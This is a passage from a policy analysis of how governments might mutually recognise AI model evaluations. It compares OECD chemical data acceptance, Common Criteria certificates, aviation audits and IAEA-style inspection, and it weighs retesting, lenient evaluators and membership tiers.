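The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, took a different approach to chemicals. A company that sells the same chemical in many countries could face separate safety tests in each. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains that governments wanted to avoid this duplication and the trade barriers that came with it.

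In 1981 the OECD decided that its members must accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed common test guidelines and the principles of Good Laboratory Practice. According to *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, a 1989 decision set out how governments recognise one another's checks on laboratories. Countries outside the OECD can also take part.

The OECD describes Good Laboratory Practice as covering the daily running of a laboratory, such as calibrating equipment, handling test animals and archiving results. These principles help officials abroad trust a study they did not see, whether a public or private laboratory carried it out, but they do not determine whether a chemical is safe enough to sell.

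Governments have to accept the data only "for assessment purposes", in the words of an OECD summary, and each makes its own decision about the chemical. Two governments could read the same rat study and reach opposite conclusions. A similar arrangement for AI would separate collecting evidence from judging it, so a government that wants to license models and one that only wants to advise companies could use the same test.

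In the example, inspected laboratories would run 20 evaluations a year, and the ten governments would make 200 judgements about them. Judging is much less work than testing. If each judgement took two people two weeks of studying the report, all 200 would occupy about 17 people full-time, fewer than two per government. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* similarly argues that standardised evaluations could support both voluntary and mandatory rules and make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders.

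The laboratories could be quite different. Britain could put forward its own institute, Singapore its private testing firms and the United States a federally funded research centre. Members would need to trust the inspectors who check these laboratories. They would also need to see the full reports, so this arrangement would allow little secrecy between governments.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's chemicals work saves more than €309 million a year. An earlier OECD estimate, from data for 2006–08, was about €177 million after costs. Mutual acceptance of data is a major source of the savings, but the estimates also cover test guidelines and other tools, and they come from the organisation that runs the programme. Still, governments and companies seem to save a lot by not repeating tests.

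Detailed guidelines for toxicity tests developed over decades, while AI testers are still learning how small differences in method change their results, as the Network's joint exercises showed. Governments could start by accepting data from simple benchmarks, then add data from cyber ranges or studies with human participants once they agree on exact procedures.

### Security certificates with a ceiling

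The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Under a recognition arrangement built on the standard, some members issue certificates and others only accept them. According to its Digital Security Authority, Cyprus joined in July 2025 as a "Certificate Consuming" member, which means it recognises other members' certificates without having to run its own certification scheme.

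The standard has seven levels of assurance, and evaluators examine a product more thoroughly at each higher level. But members generally recognise certificates only up to level 2. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that other members treat an ordinary certificate for level 3 or higher as a lower-level one. Recognition can extend to level 4 if the evaluators used a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements that an international technical community has developed. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, describes the same basic limits and dates the present arrangement to 2014.

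The ceiling means a government has to make its own arrangements for the products it most needs to trust. This caution is understandable because a thorough evaluation may reveal a product's weaknesses, and an agency that buys the product for secret work has more to lose if a foreign evaluator was careless. Governments would probably set a similar ceiling for AI. They might accept a foreign black-box test of a public model but want their own white-box test for biological weapons risks.

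Suppose three of the ten jurisdictions issue certificates and seven only accept them. The three could divide the 20 basic evaluations among themselves, keep the detailed evidence private and send the certificates abroad. If each of the three also wanted its own in-depth test of every model, that would add 60 evaluations, and the other seven would still have only the basic certificates.

As with the collaborative profiles, specialists from several countries could agree on every detail of one type of AI test. Governments could then recognise more demanding versions of that test, but not of other tests.

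### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization whose members would trust one another's regulators. The organization would set minimum standards and certify each jurisdiction, but not companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a government had put the standards into law and could enforce them.

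The proposal borrows from aviation and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee aviation and publishes the results. The FAA, the American regulator, can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, assesses 11 outcomes to check whether a country's laws work in practice. It also publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

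Trade restrictions would enforce the AI certificates. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. A stricter version would require members to adopt these restrictions to keep their own certificates. Governments are often tempted to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this version a government that did so would lose its own market access. Trager and colleagues concede that the stricter version would be harder to launch and that it could fall apart if a large market left.

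Under the proposal, each government would decide who tests. It outlines a licensing system for models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers or third parties would carry out the evaluations. In the example, regulators in the developers' home countries would oversee 20 evaluations, and the new organisation would audit all ten governments from time to time. The test results could stay in the home country.

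The proposal assumed that the leading AI states would soon regulate their developers. More than three years later, the United States still has no federal law that requires anyone to evaluate a frontier model, so an honest auditor could not certify the country. The other members would then have to refuse products that use American AI. Governments can ban a small country's airlines with little inconvenience to travellers, but few would be willing to cut off most of the leading AI models.

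Auditors could also be too generous to a regulator with a good reputation, which the FAA had before the 737 MAX crashes.

| Arrangement | Who tests | What other members accept | What can stay secret | Evaluations a year in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rules without recognition | Each state or the developers | The test method | All results | Up to 200 |
| Recognised approvals | The approving authority or its testers | The approval | Details not needed to recognise the approval | 20 |
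| Accepted data | Inspected public or private laboratories | The data | Little between governments | 20, with 200 separate judgements |
| Recognised certificates | Evaluators in the issuing states | Certificates up to a ceiling | The detailed evidence | 20, plus up to 60 in-depth tests |
| Certified governments | Whoever the home regulator chooses | The home regulator's oversight | Results and detailed methods | 20, plus audits of ten governments |

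### Results that governments will not share

Classified results are the hardest to fit into a system where governments accept each other's data, because a government cannot judge a report it is not allowed to read. A system that certifies governments avoids much of this problem, since its auditors look mainly at the regulator. But they may still need some classified information to decide whether the regulator's tests are good enough.

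Trager and colleagues suggest learning from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency decided to consider intelligence from its member states. It let only a few staff see this material, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general in private, and the agency kept its own ability to check what they said.

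An AI organisation could handle some test results the same way. A government might also recommend a safety standard without revealing the test behind it, though Trager and colleagues accept that other members would find such a recommendation less persuasive. Those members would have particular reason to doubt it if the standard favoured that government's own companies.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests sharing the most sensitive test methods only between institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. This is realistic, but it would leave out most of the world. The excluded governments could receive a short conclusion about each model, so they would learn of a danger but could not check the evidence.

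### Models that change after the test

Developers keep changing their models after an evaluation, so a certificate may soon be out of date. If each of the 20 models needed a new evaluation every month, even full mutual recognition would require 240 evaluations a year, more than the 200 needed for all ten jurisdictions to test every model once.

A regime would therefore need a rule about which changes require a new test. New training that improves a model's hacking skills should probably trigger one, while a change to the chat window's layout should not. Many changes would fall in between, and developers would have a reason to call them minor.

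The driverless-car rules reduce the need for constant retesting by requiring manufacturers to have their safety management checked and to monitor their vehicles on the road. AI evaluators could similarly check how a developer decides when to retest. They would also need to repeat some tests without notice, because a developer may not follow its written procedure.

France and Germany both offer IT product evaluations with a fixed time limit, as a faster alternative to full Common Criteria evaluations. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies recognise each other's certificates under an agreement published by ANSSI, the French agency. They promise to keep the level of assurance comparable and to discuss their methods openly. An AI certificate from a fixed-time test could state how long the evaluators had and expire after a few months. It would offer less assurance than a long investigation,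 but outside evaluators of frontier models seldom get to do one.

### The United States and China

The United States and China both belong to the 1998 vehicle agreement, and both supported the driverless-car rules. This is encouraging evidence that rivals can write technical rules together. It is weaker evidence that they would accept each other's AI evaluations, because neither had joined the 1958 agreement by the time of UNECE's guide, and because AI evaluation results, unlike car test results, could help someone attack a power station.

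Trager and colleagues think the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or civil nuclear power. They want American regulators to oversee American developers and Chinese regulators to oversee Chinese ones, partly because a government might use an international monitoring body to learn how a rival's best models work. But each government would then have to trust a rival's regulator to oversee that rival's most dangerous models.

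A laboratory in a third country could do some of the testing. At least one certification body in the Common Criteria arrangement has evaluated software from the Chinese company Huawei, so a product can be evaluated even if its maker is not from a friendly country. A laboratory in Singapore could run the same test on publicly downloadable American and Chinese models, and both governments could examine the method. Persuading either government to hand over an unreleased model would be harder.

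Friendly governments could also form a club with stricter rules and keep a looser agreement for everyone else. Trager and colleagues expect a club to be quicker to set up and more willing to share secrets, but outsiders would be less likely to follow its standards. Friendly governments are not guaranteed access either, as Britain found in September 2026.

### States without testers

A government without testers can accept foreign certificates, as Cyprus does for IT security. It gets useful information at little cost, but it cannot easily tell when a certificate is wrong. The issuing states may also ignore dangers that matter mainly elsewhere, such as failures in a language few of their own citizens speak.

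A vote on the rules would help with the second problem. Members of the 1958 vehicle agreement vote on new regulations, which need a four-fifths majority. Australia, which issues no approvals, said the forum had let it influence the driverless-car rules. Small countries could also share a regional institute. Adan and colleagues support this idea, and Ziosi and colleagues list it among the open questions for the Network.

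Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a government could ask the International AI Organization to monitor companies on its behalf but would keep the power to punish them. Aviation offers a precedent for sharing expertise. After an audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there. Monitoring domestic companies would not be enough for a country that imports all its frontier AI models. Its officials would mostly need training in how to read other countries' evaluations.

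### The most lenient evaluator

Under full mutual recognition, a developer needs only one evaluation to reach all ten markets, so it may look for the easiest evaluation. If one jurisdiction passed every model, developers could take all 20 models there, and the other nine governments would have to accept the results.

Vehicle authorities have some protection against this because they can refuse approvals from an incompetent authority. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a procedure that gives them 14 days to comment on another authority's assessment methods before its first approvals and again whenever it changes those methods. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards organisation, has testing bodies review one another.

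Repeating some of the tests would be a stronger check. Suppose a lenient evaluator had wrongly passed five of the 20 models. If other members retested four of the 20 at random, they would have about a 72% chance of including at least one of the five. They would still need the skill to notice the problem and enough access to repeat the test properly. But four extra evaluations a year would be worth the effort if the risk of exposure made evaluators more careful.

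A regime could also remove the choice by requiring each developer to use evaluators approved by its home government. Developers could then look for more lenient evaluators only by moving to another country, but a home government that wanted its companies to succeed might be lenient itself. If governments agreed to accept the evaluation data, this would limit the damage from lenient evaluators or governments, because each government could still reject a model after reading the report.

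### Tiers of membership

Adan and colleagues would let governments join the Network at different levels. Core members would need an established AI safety institute or a similar body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an earlier stage, could join working groups and see some of the material but not vote. Other governments, companies, universities and international organisations could be observers and help with particular projects.

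Under one proposal, China could become an associate, or Chinese laboratories could join as observers without their government. Temporary projects would let both sides try working together without a permanent commitment. Companies could contribute expertise as observers but would have no vote, which should reduce their influence over the people who test their products.

Some governments may resent being placed in a lower tier, particularly if they cannot vote on rules that affect their own companies. Requiring an institute could also encourage countries to set one up for status. Adan and colleagues favour regional institutes because they recognise that one in every country would waste resources.

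The proposal also rests on a 2024 assumption that Britain and the United States would probably hold the permanent places in a small secretariat. The American centre has since lost influence, while the European Commission has gained some. Setting tiers by task would make it easier to adapt to such changes. A country could issue certificates for language tests and accept other members' certificates for cyber tests, much as members of the 1958 vehicle agreement choose which regulations to apply.

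### A central international tester

One international body could instead run all 20 evaluations and send the results to every member. Small countries would no longer depend on an ally's goodwill, and developers would deal with one team. By Stein and colleagues' estimate, the body would need 17 to 170 people to run the tests. If ten governments split the cost of an institute with the same budget as Britain's, about $80 million a year, each would pay $8 million, roughly what Singapore spends on its own.

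Independence would also make the results more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's regular checks and said people would put less trust in a sign saying the building's owner had done the checks.

Trager and colleagues nevertheless object to a central inspector modelled on the IAEA. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspector would need access to companies in the most powerful states. Inspectors might learn trade secrets and pass them to a rival. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay a response for longer than it takes AI developers to release a new model.

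Supporters could reply that a tester need only publish its findings and leave each government to act on them. Its staff could work on the developer's own servers, which would reduce the risk of the model being stolen, though the staff might still learn how it works. The countries with the most advanced AI could have guaranteed seats on the board, as the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology do at the IAEA. That might persuade them to join, but it would also give them influence over the body that tests their companies.

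Adan and colleagues doubt that developers would give a group of governments early access to models, even if no central body did the testing. Developers have chosen to share sensitive information with particular institutes, and they may not want it to reach a regulator such as the EU's AI Office or a country with weak cybersecurity. They probably cooperate with Britain and the United States partly because those governments can put pressure on them, which the Network cannot do.

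A smaller central body that only checked other evaluators' work could avoid some of these objections. Repeating four of the 20 evaluations would take the equivalent of roughly 3 to 33 full-time staff. The body could begin with models that are already public, so it would not need early access. It could also help members decide whose results to trust.

Even this smaller body could test unreleased models only if developers agreed or governments compelled them. Members could jointly keep a model off their markets until the body had tested it, but most would first have to pass new laws.
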